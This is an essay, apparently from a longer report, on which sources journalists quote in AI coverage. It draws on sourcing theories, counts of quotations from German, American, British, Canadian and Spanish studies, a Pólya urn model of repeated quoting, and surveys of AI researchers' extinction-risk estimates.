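Gans divided source selection into availability, meaning how sources and journalists reach each other, and suitability, meaning which available people journalists choose. He compared the relationship to a dance in which sources usually lead. Sources' access depends on how much they want publicity, how powerful they are, whether they can supply what reporters need, and how close they are to reporters geographically and socially. Journalists then prefer people who have been useful before, who save them work, and who seem reliable, honest, authoritative and articulate.

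This theory predicts that people who need publicity will dominate AI news. Company heads need it to attract customers and investors, and campaigners need it to reach the public. It also predicts some turnover, since editors get bored. In 1975 Newsweek's top editors hung up a map of an imaginary island to which they "banished" sources who had appeared too often, usually for a year. But boredom in one newsroom doesn't stop another from calling the same person. Kurzweil had long features in Rolling Stone, Newsweek, The New York Times and Time within about two years.

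In 1990, the political scientist W. Lance Bennett argued that journalists "index" the range of views in the news to the range they hear in mainstream political debate. In his account, reporters quote critics from outside government when officials disagree, but mostly leave them out when officials agree, however good their arguments. The American debate before the Gulf War, in which negotiation went almost unmentioned, fits this pattern. According to the journalism course text *News Sources*, researchers have found deference to powerful sources in many countries, though journalists' trust in particular institutions varies a good deal.

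Bennett was writing about government policy, so applying his theory to AI means counting company leaders among the powerful. The theory then predicts that warnings about superintelligence will get more coverage once ministers and chief executives repeat them, and that people who think superintelligence isn't coming will get little coverage until someone powerful agrees with them. If a newspaper gave these skeptics plenty of space while governments and companies all expected transformative AI, that would be evidence against the theory.

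Rae Goodell's *The Visible Scientists* (1977) found that scientists whom the public knows by name tended to work on a hot topic, court controversy, speak well, have a colourful image and enjoy a solid reputation. Anter's *Mein Text, meine Meinung, meine Wissenschaftlerin?* (2021), a German study of how journalists choose scientists, describes how journalists select people whom other journalists have already quoted, so a few become very prominent without being the most expert. Researchers call this a Matthew effect. If AI coverage follows the same pattern, journalists will ask a famous computer scientist about jobs, elections and war as well as computers.

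In 2013 the German media researcher Daniel Nölleke listed the "expert factors" that make a person valuable to journalists. He modelled them on news values, the features that make an event worth reporting. Lüders and colleagues summarise the factors as mostly practical or superficial, such as reliability, prominence, attractiveness and a concise way of speaking. This suggests that a forecaster who predicts advanced AI in 2029 will be quoted more than an equally qualified one who gives a one-in-ten chance by 2030 and even odds by 2050. Lüders and colleagues object that knowledge has too small a place in the theory. They expect it to count as well, because people without political power have little claim to speak about a new technology unless they understand it.

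Lutz Hagen's "opportune witnesses" are sources whose statements support the slant of a story. In a 1992 study, Hagen examined how five German daily newspapers covered a dispute about the national census. He measured each paper's line by averaging the slant of its journalists' own statements, and found that the sources it quoted leaned the same way. The papers did this mostly by quoting people whose general position suited them, and much less by selecting convenient remarks from people on all sides. For AI, the theory predicts that a story meant to alarm will quote someone like Yudkowsky, while a story about business opportunities will quote a company founder.

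But a story can also match its sources because the reporter started without an opinion and adopted the expert's. Counting printed quotations can't distinguish this from choosing experts who already agree with the reporter, so Anter interviewed 16 print journalists in spring 2020. They said they did not consistently choose scientists who agreed with them. They often called a scientist because they knew too little to have a view, and finding out a scientist's position in advance was more work than finding out whether the person was good with the media.

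Journalists have reason to deny slanting their stories, so their denials in interviews are weak evidence. Most of the content analyses that Anter reviews did find opportune witnesses. Her point about the extra work applies least to the most famous people. Reporters already know roughly what Yudkowsky or Altman will say, so they can easily choose whichever one fits the slant they want.

Newspapers with opposite views of AI should quote the same few people if fame matters most, as Goodell's idea suggests, but different people if agreement with the newspaper's view matters most, as Hagen's suggests.

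### How repetition can create stars

Newsrooms could end up quoting the same few people even if nobody had better qualifications, a better manner or more convenient opinions. Suppose ten AI experts are equal in these respects, and a hat holds one ticket for each of them. Whenever reporters need a quotation, they draw a ticket, quote that person, and put the ticket back with an extra one bearing the same name. At the start, everyone has a 10 percent chance of being quoted. After the first quotation, the expert who was drawn holds two of the 11 tickets, or 18 percent, and the other nine have about 9 percent each.

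If ten experts start with one quotation each, and each expert's chance of being quoted next is proportional to the number of quotations they already have, the three most quoted will have, on average, about 63 percent of all quotations in the long run. If quotations were shared equally, any three would have 30 percent. Mathematicians call this model a Pólya urn.

This happens because the extra tickets make each lopsided split of the quotations as likely as each even one. For the first two quotations, the chance that one expert, Ana, gets both is 1/10 times 2/11, or 1/55. The chance that Ana and another expert, Ben, get one each is 1/10 times 1/11, doubled because either could go first, which is also 1/55. Two quotations can be divided among ten people in 55 ways, all equally likely.

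This is true for any number of quotations. An even division can arise in more orders than a lopsided one, but the extra tickets make each order of the lopsided one more likely, and the two effects cancel exactly. Without the extra tickets, even divisions would be much more likely than lopsided ones.

If every division of the quotes among ten experts is equally likely, the most quoted expert gets an average of 29.3 percent of them in the long run, the second 19.3 percent, the third 14.3 percent and the least quoted 1 percent. The shares are distributed like the pieces of a stick broken at nine random points. They also follow the same pattern as the shares of total burning time among ten light bulbs that fail at random without wearing out, which makes the averages easier to calculate. While all ten bulbs are lit, the first failure takes on average a tenth of an average lifetime. The next takes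 a further ninth, then an eighth, and so on until the last bulb burns alone for one more lifetime. The longest-lived bulb therefore lasts 1/10 + 1/9 + ... + 1 = 2.93 average lifetimes. Since each expert's share averages a tenth of the total, the most quoted expert's share averages 2.93 tenths, or 29.3 percent.

The outcome depends on how much each quotation raises a person's chance of being quoted again. If everyone starts with ten tickets instead of one, a single quotation matters less, and the top three experts can expect only about 40 percent of the quotations. If each quotation doubles a person's tickets, one expert ends up with nearly all the quotations.

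This model illustrates a mechanism, and nobody has fitted it to data. Real experts differ in knowledge and charm, editors get bored, and new people enter the field. But the model shows why readers shouldn't treat fame as proof of superior knowledge. Anyone who saw only the final totals would think the top three were better than the others, but the model assumes they are not, and different early draws would have made other people famous.

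### The people who want the call

Many experts, or their employers, contact journalists first. Gans pointed out that news organisations do not normally pay their sources, so they attract people whom someone else pays to talk. An AI company can provide a chief executive, a demonstration and a press officer who answers in the evening. The Reuters Institute notes that many university press offices can't match this, although they have become more professional.

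Companies have also hired many of the academics whom a reporter might call for an independent view. One British journalist complained to the Reuters Institute that "every academic in the field ends up working at DeepMind". Academics with company ties appear in the news far more than others, but it is unclear whether companies make scientists famous or hire those who already are.

A new book gives journalists a news peg, a reason to interview its author now. It also gives the author a publicist and a good reason to accept every invitation. Kurzweil made extensive use of these advantages. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a title that could go into a headline unedited, and gave many interviews about it. Someone with equally strong views but no book would have had to wait for another news peg.

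Campaign groups do similar work for a cause. They keep lists of people willing to talk, and many coach their speakers to make a point in one sentence. They can also create news events. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Two months later the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. Both gave reporters a story and a list of eminent signatories to call. *Doom Inc*, a critical article in the Canadian business publication The Logic, links the headlines about AI risk to a coordinated and well-funded movement of this kind. That may explain why the warnings reached the news when they did, but it doesn't show whether they are right. The same is true of company publicity, which has more money behind it.

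Other experts talk to reporters out of a sense of duty. Michael Wooldridge, then head of computer science at Oxford, told the Reuters Institute that being a commentator was now part of the job. Kate Devlin of King's College London wanted to correct myths about AI. But some academics are reluctant to speak to the media, and employees may not be allowed to.

The people journalists don't quote may hold different opinions from the people they do. According to Gans, enlisted men supplied only 13 percent of the quotations in Newsweek's 1967 stories about the Vietnam War, while generals and other officers supplied half. Reporters had difficulty interviewing enlisted men, who were generally less optimistic about the war than the officers. A newspaper that learns about an AI company only from its executives could miss a similar difference of opinion, though the Vietnam example cannot show that one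 exists.

Refusals to be interviewed can distort coverage even when reporters choose fairly. In a hypothetical group of 100 experts, 80 are unsure when transformative AI will come and 20 feel certain. If a tenth of the unsure experts and half of the certain ones agree to interviews, reporters can talk to eight who are unsure and ten who feel certain. A reporter who picks one of these 18 at random is more likely to quote one who feels certain, even though most of the 100 are unsure.

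### When scientists speak for more than science

In the Canadian study *Entraîner l'actualité* (2023), Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues looked closely at well-known scientists with several roles. They used software to find the names in 7,244 articles about AI from five Canadian publications between 2012 and 2021, and interviewed 14 journalists. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, appeared 491 times in 344 articles. Hinton appeared 190 times. The physicist Stephen Hawking, the most frequent critical voice, appeared 71 times, and the Terminator appeared 79 times. Yves Gingras, a prominent historian and sociologist of science in Quebec, appeared eight times.

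These figures count every appearance of a name, including repeats within an article, so they measure visibility, not quotations. The interviews help explain them. One journalist asked who could talk about AI better than the person making it. A freelancer said it was hard to stay critical with someone like Bengio, who explains things well and knows vastly more than the reporter. These reporters did consider knowledge, as Lüders and colleagues would expect, but they treated knowing how to build AI as the same as knowing what it would do to society.

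Dandurand and colleagues argue that these scientists spoke for more than their research field. Bengio directed Mila, a Montreal AI institute, and co-founded Element AI, which the American company ServiceNow bought in 2020. Hinton advised both Google and the Vector Institute in Toronto. Joëlle Pineau divided her time between McGill University and Facebook. All three had held advisory or decision-making posts at CIFAR, a research organisation that distributed federal AI money, some of it to laboratories they led. In their English summary, *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*, Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023) call such scientists "spokespeople for this network" of public agencies, universities and companies.

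Their clearest example is from 2020, when Bengio toured the media to promote a COVID-19 app that Mila had developed. In the Montreal Gazette he talked about how political leaders should win people's trust and what public support the app would need. He was speaking for an institution with a product, on a subject far from his expertise in machine learning, and his fame as a scientist got him the interview. This is what we would expect from Goodell's theory.

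Bennett's theory also fits the Canadian case. The federal government had committed more than a billion dollars to AI, and universities and companies supported the plan. One journalist told the researchers that everybody in the sector now said the same thing. None of the 14 journalists raised the close ties between government, industry and universities as a problem for democracy.

The researchers' explanation of what the scientists said is less convincing. They argue that AI scientists promote AI because they have invested careers, money and reputations in it. Yet Bengio had campaigned against autonomous weapons, and he signed the letter asking for a pause. Dandurand and colleagues reply that the letter also promoted "responsible AI" and distracted people from existing harms. If both praise and alarm serve the network, it is hard to think of a statement that would count against the theory.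 Their summary, published on 20 April 2023, described Hinton as an advocate of AI with a vested interest in its success. The following month he left Google and signed the statement on extinction.

Hinton was no less visible after he changed his mind. Reporters who had called him for years to explain AI now called him about its dangers. By 2025, some people in Canadian AI were complaining that his and Bengio's warnings crowded out other subjects. Rebecca Finlay, head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, told The Logic that she valued their commitment but that there was "only so much oxygen" they could take up. She wondered whether others should lead on other aspects of innovation. Bengio answered that cautionary voices like his matter more as the technology becomes more powerful.

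## Who is quoted in coverage of AI, and how does that shape the story?

Finlay's remark about oxygen assumes that a few famous people take up much of the space in AI coverage. Counting sources is one way to check this, and Lüders and colleagues made the most detailed recent count. They collected 905 articles about ChatGPT and similar text-generating tools, published between November 2022 and April 2024 in ten German newspapers and magazines, including *Bild*, *Die Zeit* and *Der Spiegel*. Journalists quoted someone on the technology in 689 of these articles. Those articles had 1,247 sources in total, about two each.

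Those figures count appearances, so a person quoted in three articles counts three times. The 1,247 appearances belong to 860 people, and 715 of them, or 83 percent, appeared only once. Altman appeared 32 times and the entrepreneur Elon Musk 33 times, which together make up about 5 percent of the total.

### Companies and scientists in ten German newspapers

People from companies made 375 of the appearances and people from science made 372, or about 30 percent each. Politicians made 12 percent, and people from education and from the arts made about 6 percent each. These German figures seem at first to contradict several earlier researchers, who concluded that companies dominate AI news.

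But some scientists work for organisations with a stake in the technology, such as Google DeepMind, and Lüders and colleagues found 54 appearances by such people. Counting these as company voices gives companies 34 percent of the appearances and science 26 percent. It also widens the companies' lead from three appearances, which could easily be chance, to 111, which almost certainly isn't. The researchers couldn't confirm that all 54 appearances were by people from profit-making firms, so 34 percent is the most companies could have after this correction.

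Science reporters rarely quote companies as often as scientists. In earlier studies of press coverage of stem cells, cloning and infectious diseases, scientists were usually the largest group quoted. Lüders and colleagues suggest that companies become more central once people expect a technology to make or cost money, as happened with carbon capture and storage.

### Builders, researchers and judges

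Lüders and colleagues also sorted people by expertise, because where people work doesn't show what they know. A performative expert can build AI applications but may not be able to explain in detail how they work. The researchers' example is Blake Lemoine, a software engineer who was on the Google team behind the language model LaMDA. An epistemic expert, such as Kristian Kersting, a professor of AI in Darmstadt, studies the technology scientifically and can explain what it does and where it fails. An evaluating expert, such as Sandra Wachter, who works on technology and regulation at Oxford, has followed AI closely enough to judge its consequences.

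About 730 of the 1,247 appearances were by experts. The rest were mostly by politicians and by people who described using AI or being affected by it. Of the expert appearances, 41 percent were performative (by people who build AI), 25 percent evaluating and 20 percent epistemic (by people who study how the systems work). German readers heard from builders twice as often as from epistemic experts, 301 times compared with 150.

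The tie between companies and science hid the different roles in which scientists appeared. Of the 372 appearances by scientists, 147 were as epistemic experts, 92 as evaluating experts and 133 as neither. A scientist who only describes writing papers with ChatGPT, for example, counts as a user, like a pupil who does homework with it. Only half of the evaluating experts were scientists. Others included the novelist John Grisham and Ramona Pop of a German consumer organisation. Grisham can speak about what chatbots mean for authors, but that doesn't help a reader who wants to know how reliable chatbots' answers are.

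These categories are less reliable than the figures make them look. One coder classified everybody, and a second repeated part of the work so that the researchers could measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, and researchers usually want at least 0.8. For the type of expert, alpha was 0.67 in a first trial and 0.90 in a second, after the researchers refined the rules, but it fell below 0.8 again in the final check. Lüders and colleagues therefore call their conclusions about expert types tentative. The lowest score, 0.64, was for whether a person had said anything about language models, which determines who is counted. The researchers think this score may understate the agreement, because the check covered only 81 cases and most had the same answer.

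The coding rules also classify quotes more by who is speaking than by what they say. One article quoted Altman's warning that ChatGPT was "incredibly limited" but good enough to mislead people about its greatness. Because Altman runs a company that develops AI, the coder recorded him as an expert in AI development, and would have done the same if he had praised ChatGPT.

The mix of people quoted changed within months. In the first weeks after ChatGPT's launch, journalists mostly quoted users. In April 2023, just after the Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a pause, performative experts, who build AI, made up 35 percent of those quoted, evaluating experts 18 percent and users 15 percent. The letter may have led reporters to seek people who could assess the danger, but the change didn't last. Evaluating experts overtook performative experts from July to September, and the researchers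 know of no event that explains this.

In August 2023, half of the people quoted came from companies. But between July and September, more than half of the company sources appeared as users of AI rather than sellers, for instance a manager whose staff had started writing with a chatbot.

### *The New York Times* and its "outside experts"

Companies had a much larger share in *The New York Times*. In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) sampled the newspaper's AI articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67 percent of the people quoted and 61 percent of those mentioned worked in the commercial technology industry. Only 6 percent of the people quoted came from charities, campaign groups and other civil society organisations, according to *Selective Perspectives*, the web summary of Barakat's report.

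Neither the article nor the summary gives the number of articles or people behind these percentages. With 50 quoted people, chance alone could have moved the 67 percent by about 13 points either way, which would still leave companies with more than half. With 500 people, chance could have moved it by about 4 points.

Barakat also found that the people the newspaper consulted about what a technology could do were typically from the industry, and that it called them "AI experts". It called a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, an "outside expert". Academics and civil society leaders appeared less often and were typically presented as sceptics, whatever they said. One article mentioned "civil society groups and academics" who worried about AI's harms, but named none of them.

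This part of the study relies on examples, and Barakat doesn't say how many outsiders the newspaper treated this way. The pattern could also come from ordinary reporting habits. A reporter who starts with a company's claim then calls someone to check it, and that person's role in the story is to doubt it. This can happen even if the reporter doesn't think less of professors. But a professor who believes the company is further ahead than it admits wouldn't fit that role.

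Barakat's employer, The Maybe, is a firm that studies the politics of technology, and it has an interest in the result. The notice for Computer Says Maybe's *Insight Session*, an online event about the findings, describes the team's work as supporting "a field of experts" to shape debate and policy on AI. The figures could still be right, but this interest is a reason to want the sample size. Barakat also expects other mainstream outlets to show the same pattern. The German count only partly supports this, since people from companies made about a third of the appearances there.

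### Percentages of what?

Two earlier counts also found companies ahead of academics. *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 Reuters Institute study by Brennen and Nielsen, analysed 760 articles that six British news outlets published over eight months. Counting each source once, 33 percent came from industry and 17 percent from universities. Most of the articles also had an industry matter as their news peg. A 2019 study by Chuan and colleagues, cited by Lüders and colleagues, covered 399 articles in American newspapers. Company sources appeared in 65 percent of them, researchers in 29 percent and other experts, such as ethicists, in 24 percent.

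The most recent figures come from Spain, where Eizmendi-Iraola and Peña-Fernández (2026), in *¿Quién puede hablar sobre inteligencia artificial?*, found 529 sources in 311 articles published on the websites of *El País* and *El Mundo* between January and June 2025. About 49 percent of the sources came from what they call the professional world, which includes technology executives and consultants. Academics made up 31 percent, and 13 percent came from government.

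| Count | Coverage | Percentages are shares of | Companies | Academics or scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and Nielsen | Six UK outlets, 2018 study | Different sources | 33% | 17% |
| Chuan and colleagues | US newspapers, 2019 study | Articles | 65% | 29% |
| Lüders and colleagues | Ten German titles, 2022–24 | Appearances | 30–34% | 26–30% |
| Barakat | *The New York Times*, early 2024 | People quoted | 67% | Not given separately |
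| Eizmendi-Iraola and Peña-Fernández | Two Spanish newspapers, 2025 | Sources | 49% | 31% |

The percentages in the table are shares of different things, so they don't show a trend or a ranking of countries. Suppose an article quotes one executive and two professors. Company sources are a third of the people quoted, but the share of articles with a company source is 100 percent. If the same executive appears in 30 articles, that person counts once in a tally of different sources and 30 times in a tally of appearances. The American figures of 65 and 67 percent, from five years apart, are similar but don't measure the same thing.

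The two samples also contain different kinds of articles. The German researchers left out stories about robots, medical AI and AI in general, and counted only people who talked about language models. Barakat's sample included a story about a lawsuit by Musk's social network X against a group that studies hate speech. An American newspaper will also write more about OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, which have their headquarters in the US, and can reach people inside them more easily. I wouldn't be surprised if the American and German press really do differ, but we can't tell from these two counts by how much.

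### A few stars or many voices?

The Reuters Institute's 2019 study found that a handful of people got most of the attention, which seems at first to conflict with the finding that 83 percent of German sources appeared only once. Its researchers listed the 150 AI academics in the UK and the 150 in the US most cited by other scholars, and searched for their names in 114 news outlets from 1980 to September 2019. The ten most mentioned academics in the UK received 77 percent of the mentions there, and the top ten in the US received 70 percent. More than half of the academics on each list were never mentioned.

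Both results can be true because the researchers chose whom to count in different ways. The Reuters Institute used a closed list that left out ministers, chief executives and less cited academics, so its percentages are shares of the mentions received by people on that list. Lüders and colleagues started with articles and counted whoever appeared in them.

Suppose a year of AI news contains 1,000 quotations, 100 of them from a list of 150 leading scholars. If ten of those scholars supply 75 of the 100, they account for 75 percent of the quotations from the list but 7.5 percent of all quotations. The other 900 quotations could come from 900 different people. In that case, someone who counted every source in the articles would correctly report that nearly all of them were quoted only once.

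The 83 percent is also a share of people, and appearances were less evenly spread. The 145 Germans and foreigners who appeared more than once accounted for 532 of the 1,247 appearances, or 43 percent. A longer study would find more of them, since someone who appears once in 17 months may well appear again within 39 years. The fairest comparison would be the concentration among the German scientists alone, which Lüders and colleagues don't report.

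AI news quotes many people only once and a few eminent academics regularly. People who follow the subject keep seeing those academics' names and rarely see the others twice. This probably makes readers much more likely to regard those few as spokespeople than the academics' share of all quotations would suggest.

The 2019 study also compared academics' news mentions with their citations. The ten most cited scholars in the UK had 27 percent of the citations on their list and 7.5 percent of the news mentions. In the US, the top ten had 20 percent of the citations and 3.6 percent of the mentions. The 49 academics with company ties, 16 percent of the 300, had 18 percent of the citations and 65 percent of the mentions. In the Reuters Institute's statistical model, a company tie is associated with about 35 times as many mentions in the UK and 21 times as many in the US, though with wide uncertainty.

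The paper found no link between citations and mentions, but everyone on its lists was already among the most cited people in the field. Height may not predict who scores most among professional basketball players, though it matters a great deal for becoming one. Similarly, journalists could prefer highly cited scientists to obscure ones and still ignore the difference between the 20th and the 120th on the list.

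### Visibility and standing in climate news

Climate change is the best worked example of comparing media visibility with scientific standing, because researchers also know which side each person is on. Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019), in *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility*, compared 386 climate scientists with 386 contrarians, people who publicly oppose the scientific consensus that climate change is happening, serious and mainly caused by humans. They searched for all 772 names in about 100,000 articles from news sites, newspapers and blogs, and measured standing by publications and citations in about 200,000 research papers.

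The contrarians appeared in 26,072 articles, 49 percent more than the scientists, who appeared in 17,530. Nearly all of that gap came from smaller sites and blogs, where the contrarians appeared in 23,590 articles and the scientists in 15,067. In 30 mainstream outlets that the researchers picked by hand, the two groups appeared almost equally often, in 2,482 and 2,463 articles.

The result also depended on who was on the list. Many contrarians were politicians or business people, and only 224 of the 386 had published any climate research. When Petersen and colleagues compared these 224 with the 224 most cited scientists, the contrarians' lead in all media shrank to 16,670 articles against 15,896. They report this lead as 1 percent, but it is nearly 5 percent by their own figures. In mainstream outlets, the scientists were now ahead by 38 percent.

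So the same data can show contrarians ahead by 49 percent, a tie, or scientists ahead by 38 percent. The first figure is useful to someone worried about what circulates online, and the last to someone judging how large newspapers choose between rival researchers.

Surveys find that only a few percent of climate scientists reject the consensus, so the tie in the mainstream outlets may not be fair. Giving two sides equal room when expert opinion is divided so unequally is called false balance. Petersen and colleagues suspect that reporters' search for balance explains the tie, but they found little such balance within single articles. In their closer reading of 2,256 articles from six large American and British outlets, about 7 percent featured people from both lists. In *The Wall Street Journal*, 12 percent did.

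The tie also depends on the researchers' decision to make the lists equally long. If they had compared the same 386 contrarians with the 1,000 most cited scientists, the scientists' total would have been higher. The difference between the mainstream outlets and the rest is more reliable, because the researchers used the same lists for both.

After the study was criticised for how it chose its names, Petersen, Vincent and Westerling clarified the method in their *Addendum* (2020). They took the contrarians from the websites of a conference, a sceptical report and a project that documents climate disinformation, and the scientists from citation rankings, so the contrarians were chosen partly for being outspoken and the scientists for being cited. They accept that it would be circular to show only that the contrarians were more visible or that the scientists had more standing, and they base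 their claim on comparing the two measures. Published contrarians had on average about 15 media articles for each research paper, while the top scientists had about one. This ratio is inflated for people who have written very little, since a person with one paper and 100 news articles scores 100. But a less eminent group of 162 scientists scored only 1.7, so the eminence of the comparison group doesn't explain the gap.

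The *Addendum* also makes clear that a mention does not imply agreement. An article that ridicules a contrarian adds as much to the contrarian's visibility as one that agrees.

Nobody has done the same for AI, and it would be harder. A researcher would need lists of proponents and critics, and a measure of standing that fits the question. Citations in machine learning show that a person can advance the technology, but it is much less clear that they show who can forecast its effects on society. Without a settled consensus, there is also no agreed proportion of each side to compare the coverage with. The Reuters Institute measured the visibility and standing of its 300 academics but didn't record their views.

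### Women among the sources

The share of women among sources is similarly hard to compare. In the two Spanish newspapers, Eizmendi-Iraola and Peña-Fernández found that 142 of the 529 sources, or 27 percent, were women, with almost the same share in each paper. Women made up 19 percent of the sources in technology stories, 37 percent in health and 40 percent in education. In stories about AI as a contest between great powers, they made up 20 percent. Seven of the 23 people who got an interview of their own were women. Men wrote 59 percent of the articles and women 15 percent, and most of the others carried no individual's name.

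Eizmendi-Iraola and Peña-Fernández conclude that newspapers may amplify the inequality of the technology sector instead of merely reflecting it. Their data can't settle this, because they didn't measure what share of potential sources were women. The technology pages would reflect the field exactly if women were 19 percent of Spain's AI specialists, but the newspapers would be making the imbalance much worse if the share were 35 percent. Women's overall share in AI coverage is close to the 29 percent that an international monitoring project found for Spanish news in general, so AI coverage as a whole is not much more male than the rest of the news.

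The Reuters Institute's lists supply a baseline, though only for the academic elite. Women were 18 of the 300 most cited academics, or 6 percent, and had 6.7 percent of the press mentions. Their share of mentions was above the baseline in the United States, where eight women had 11 percent, and below it in Britain, where ten women had 1.4 percent. With so few people, one well-known woman can change a country's figure, so the data don't prove that the press either amplifies or corrects the gender imbalance.

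The Spanish figures on roles also don't fully match the researchers' conclusions. Women who appeared were slightly more likely than men to appear as experts, though the researchers write that women appear more as witnesses to personal experience and men more as authorities. Men dominate the expert quotations mainly because nearly three times as many men appear.

### Do sources change the tone?

Company people may supply a third or more of the voices in AI coverage. The best evidence on whether that coverage is flattering comes from *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), which analysed 208 articles from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*. The articles appeared between July 2021 and June 2022, so the study describes the press just before ChatGPT. Three trained students judged, among other things, whether each article stressed AI's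 benefits or its drawbacks.

The coverage was more sober than its reputation. Benefits came first in 46 percent of the articles and costs in 37 percent, and more than half mentioned shortcomings in what AI could do. Few articles made grand promises, and more said that AI had disappointed. These promises often took up one or two sentences and came from people in industry who were developing the product.

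Vicsek and colleagues then looked at whether the sources had a personal stake in the tool under discussion. They counted a university researcher who had developed a tool as invested in it, just like a company's head of sales.

| Sources in the article | Number of articles | Mainly stressed benefits | Mainly stressed costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the tool | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
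| Only others, or no sources | 41 | 12% | 71% |

Whether the source worked for a company made much less difference by itself. Of the articles that quoted someone from a company, 51 percent stressed benefits, compared with 43 percent of those that quoted an outside expert. A reporter who quotes a professor instead of a company engineer may still not get an independent view, because the professor may be describing their own system.

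Tone also varied by newspaper. *The Wall Street Journal*, which supplied nearly half of the sample, stressed benefits in 58 percent of its articles, compared with 38 percent for *The New York Times* and 29 percent for *The Washington Post*. If tone depended only on the newspaper, the share of positive articles in each group should fall roughly between 29 and 58 percent. In the table it ranges from 12 to 71 percent, so the newspaper can't account for the whole difference.

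The subject of an article might determine both its sources and its tone. When a company launches a product, the reporter talks to the people who made it and the story is cheerful. When an algorithm wrongly flags people as criminals, the reporter talks to its critics and the story is grim. Activists appeared in only eight of the 208 articles, and seven of those mainly stressed costs. The activists may have made those stories negative, or reporters may have quoted them because the subject was already negative. Telling which is right would require comparing articles that cover the same event but quote different sources.

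Reporters can also add criticism of their own, which is why drawbacks still dominated in about a fifth of the articles with only invested sources. The share was 38 percent in *The New York Times* and 7 percent in *The Wall Street Journal*. A high share of industry voices, such as Barakat later found in *The New York Times*, therefore does not prove that coverage is friendly.

It is less certain how much of the sober tone remained after ChatGPT's release. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. The study found fascination with ChatGPT, but also more critical coverage than earlier writing on the subject had assumed. In the Spanish newspapers of 2025, 34 percent of articles were optimistic about AI as a motor of progress, and 30 percent were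 about threats and risks.

### What a count of names leaves out

Lüders and colleagues used software to identify sources by their personal names. Their count therefore leaves out unnamed sources, such as the "civil society groups and academics" Barakat noticed and the experts in a phrase like "experts warn", which may be the line that readers remember.

A count also gives a long interview the same weight as a closing sentence. In *Newsweek*'s 2009 profile, it would find two voices for Kurzweil, including his own, and two against, although he got far more room than the other three. Researchers could measure the number of words, position in the article or whether a voice appears in the headline, but this would take much more work per article.

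None of these studies checked whether the sources were right, though some of what the sources said can now be checked. A researcher could take every forecast in the German articles of early 2023 about what chatbots would do within two years, and compare how accurate the builders, the epistemic experts and the novelists were. That would be a better measure of the quality of the sourcing than each group's share of the sources.

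The largest omission for stories about transformative AI is what the sources think of it, which their employers and the tone of the coverage don't reveal. Vicsek and colleagues have a category for former company employees, and 56 percent of the articles that quoted one mainly stressed costs. Their example is Gebru, whom Google dismissed after a dispute. In a later sample, Hinton, another former Google employee, would belong in the same category, also in articles that stress dangers. But Gebru is a critic of transformative AI, while Hinton is a proponent who fears it. A newspaper that quoted only Hinton would get the same score as one that quoted only Gebru.

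## How far do the best-known voices differ from the wider body of experts?

Unlike a count of sources, a survey of experts can show, within limits, whether a printed opinion is common or rare among them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) begins with two estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about the dangers of AI, puts it at 99 percent, while Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero.

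A reporter who quotes both Yampolskiy and LeCun covers nearly the whole range of risk estimates, but readers still don't know where other experts stand. The same two quotations could come from three different groups of 100 experts. In group A, the other 98 people all say 1 percent. In group B, they all say 50 percent. In group C, 49 say 2 percent and 49 say 98 percent. A reader who averages the two quoted estimates will guess about 50 percent, which is the usual estimate in group B but nobody's in A or C.

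Adding more famous names doesn't give a much better picture of expert opinion. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), named after insiders' term for the probability of an AI catastrophe, lists these estimates: 0 percent for LeCun, about 50 for Geoffrey Hinton and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and almost 100 for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy. The average of these five is about 60 percent. For its own scenarios, the paper draws on a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful systems. Experts who have never announced a number can't appear on such a list, and someone with a startling number has more reason to announce it.

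### How likely do AI researchers think extinction is?

In the autumn of 2023, Katja Grace's Berkeley group, AI Impacts, put the question to many more people. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote to researchers who had published in six leading AI venues during the previous year, and 2,778 of them, or 15 percent, replied. The team also gave randomly chosen groups different versions of the question about extinction to test the effect of the wording.

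| Event whose probability the researchers estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median, or middle answer, is far below the mean because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. If ten researchers answered 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70 percent, the median would be 5 percent and the mean 16.3 percent, almost exactly the result in the first row. Four of those ten put the chance at 10 percent or more, as did between 38 and 51 percent of respondents in the real survey, depending on the question.

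The typical researcher's estimate of 5 percent is far from Yampolskiy's. It is numerically close to LeCun's, but a one-in-20 chance of extinction calls for very different behaviour from no chance at all. Many researchers were both hopeful and worried. About 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome.

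The rows of the table are logically inconsistent. Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be the more probable of the two, yet its median was twice as high. No respondent contradicted themselves, because different people answered each version. The question that named a mechanism drew higher estimates, perhaps because a mechanism makes the event easier to picture.

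Wording can matter far more than this. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study of college graduates in which the median estimate of extinction risk was 5 percent when participants answered in percentages. When they answered in odds, after seeing examples of rare events such as a lightning strike, it was 1 in 15 million, nearly a million times lower. AI researchers are more used to numbers than most people, which may protect them a little from this effect.

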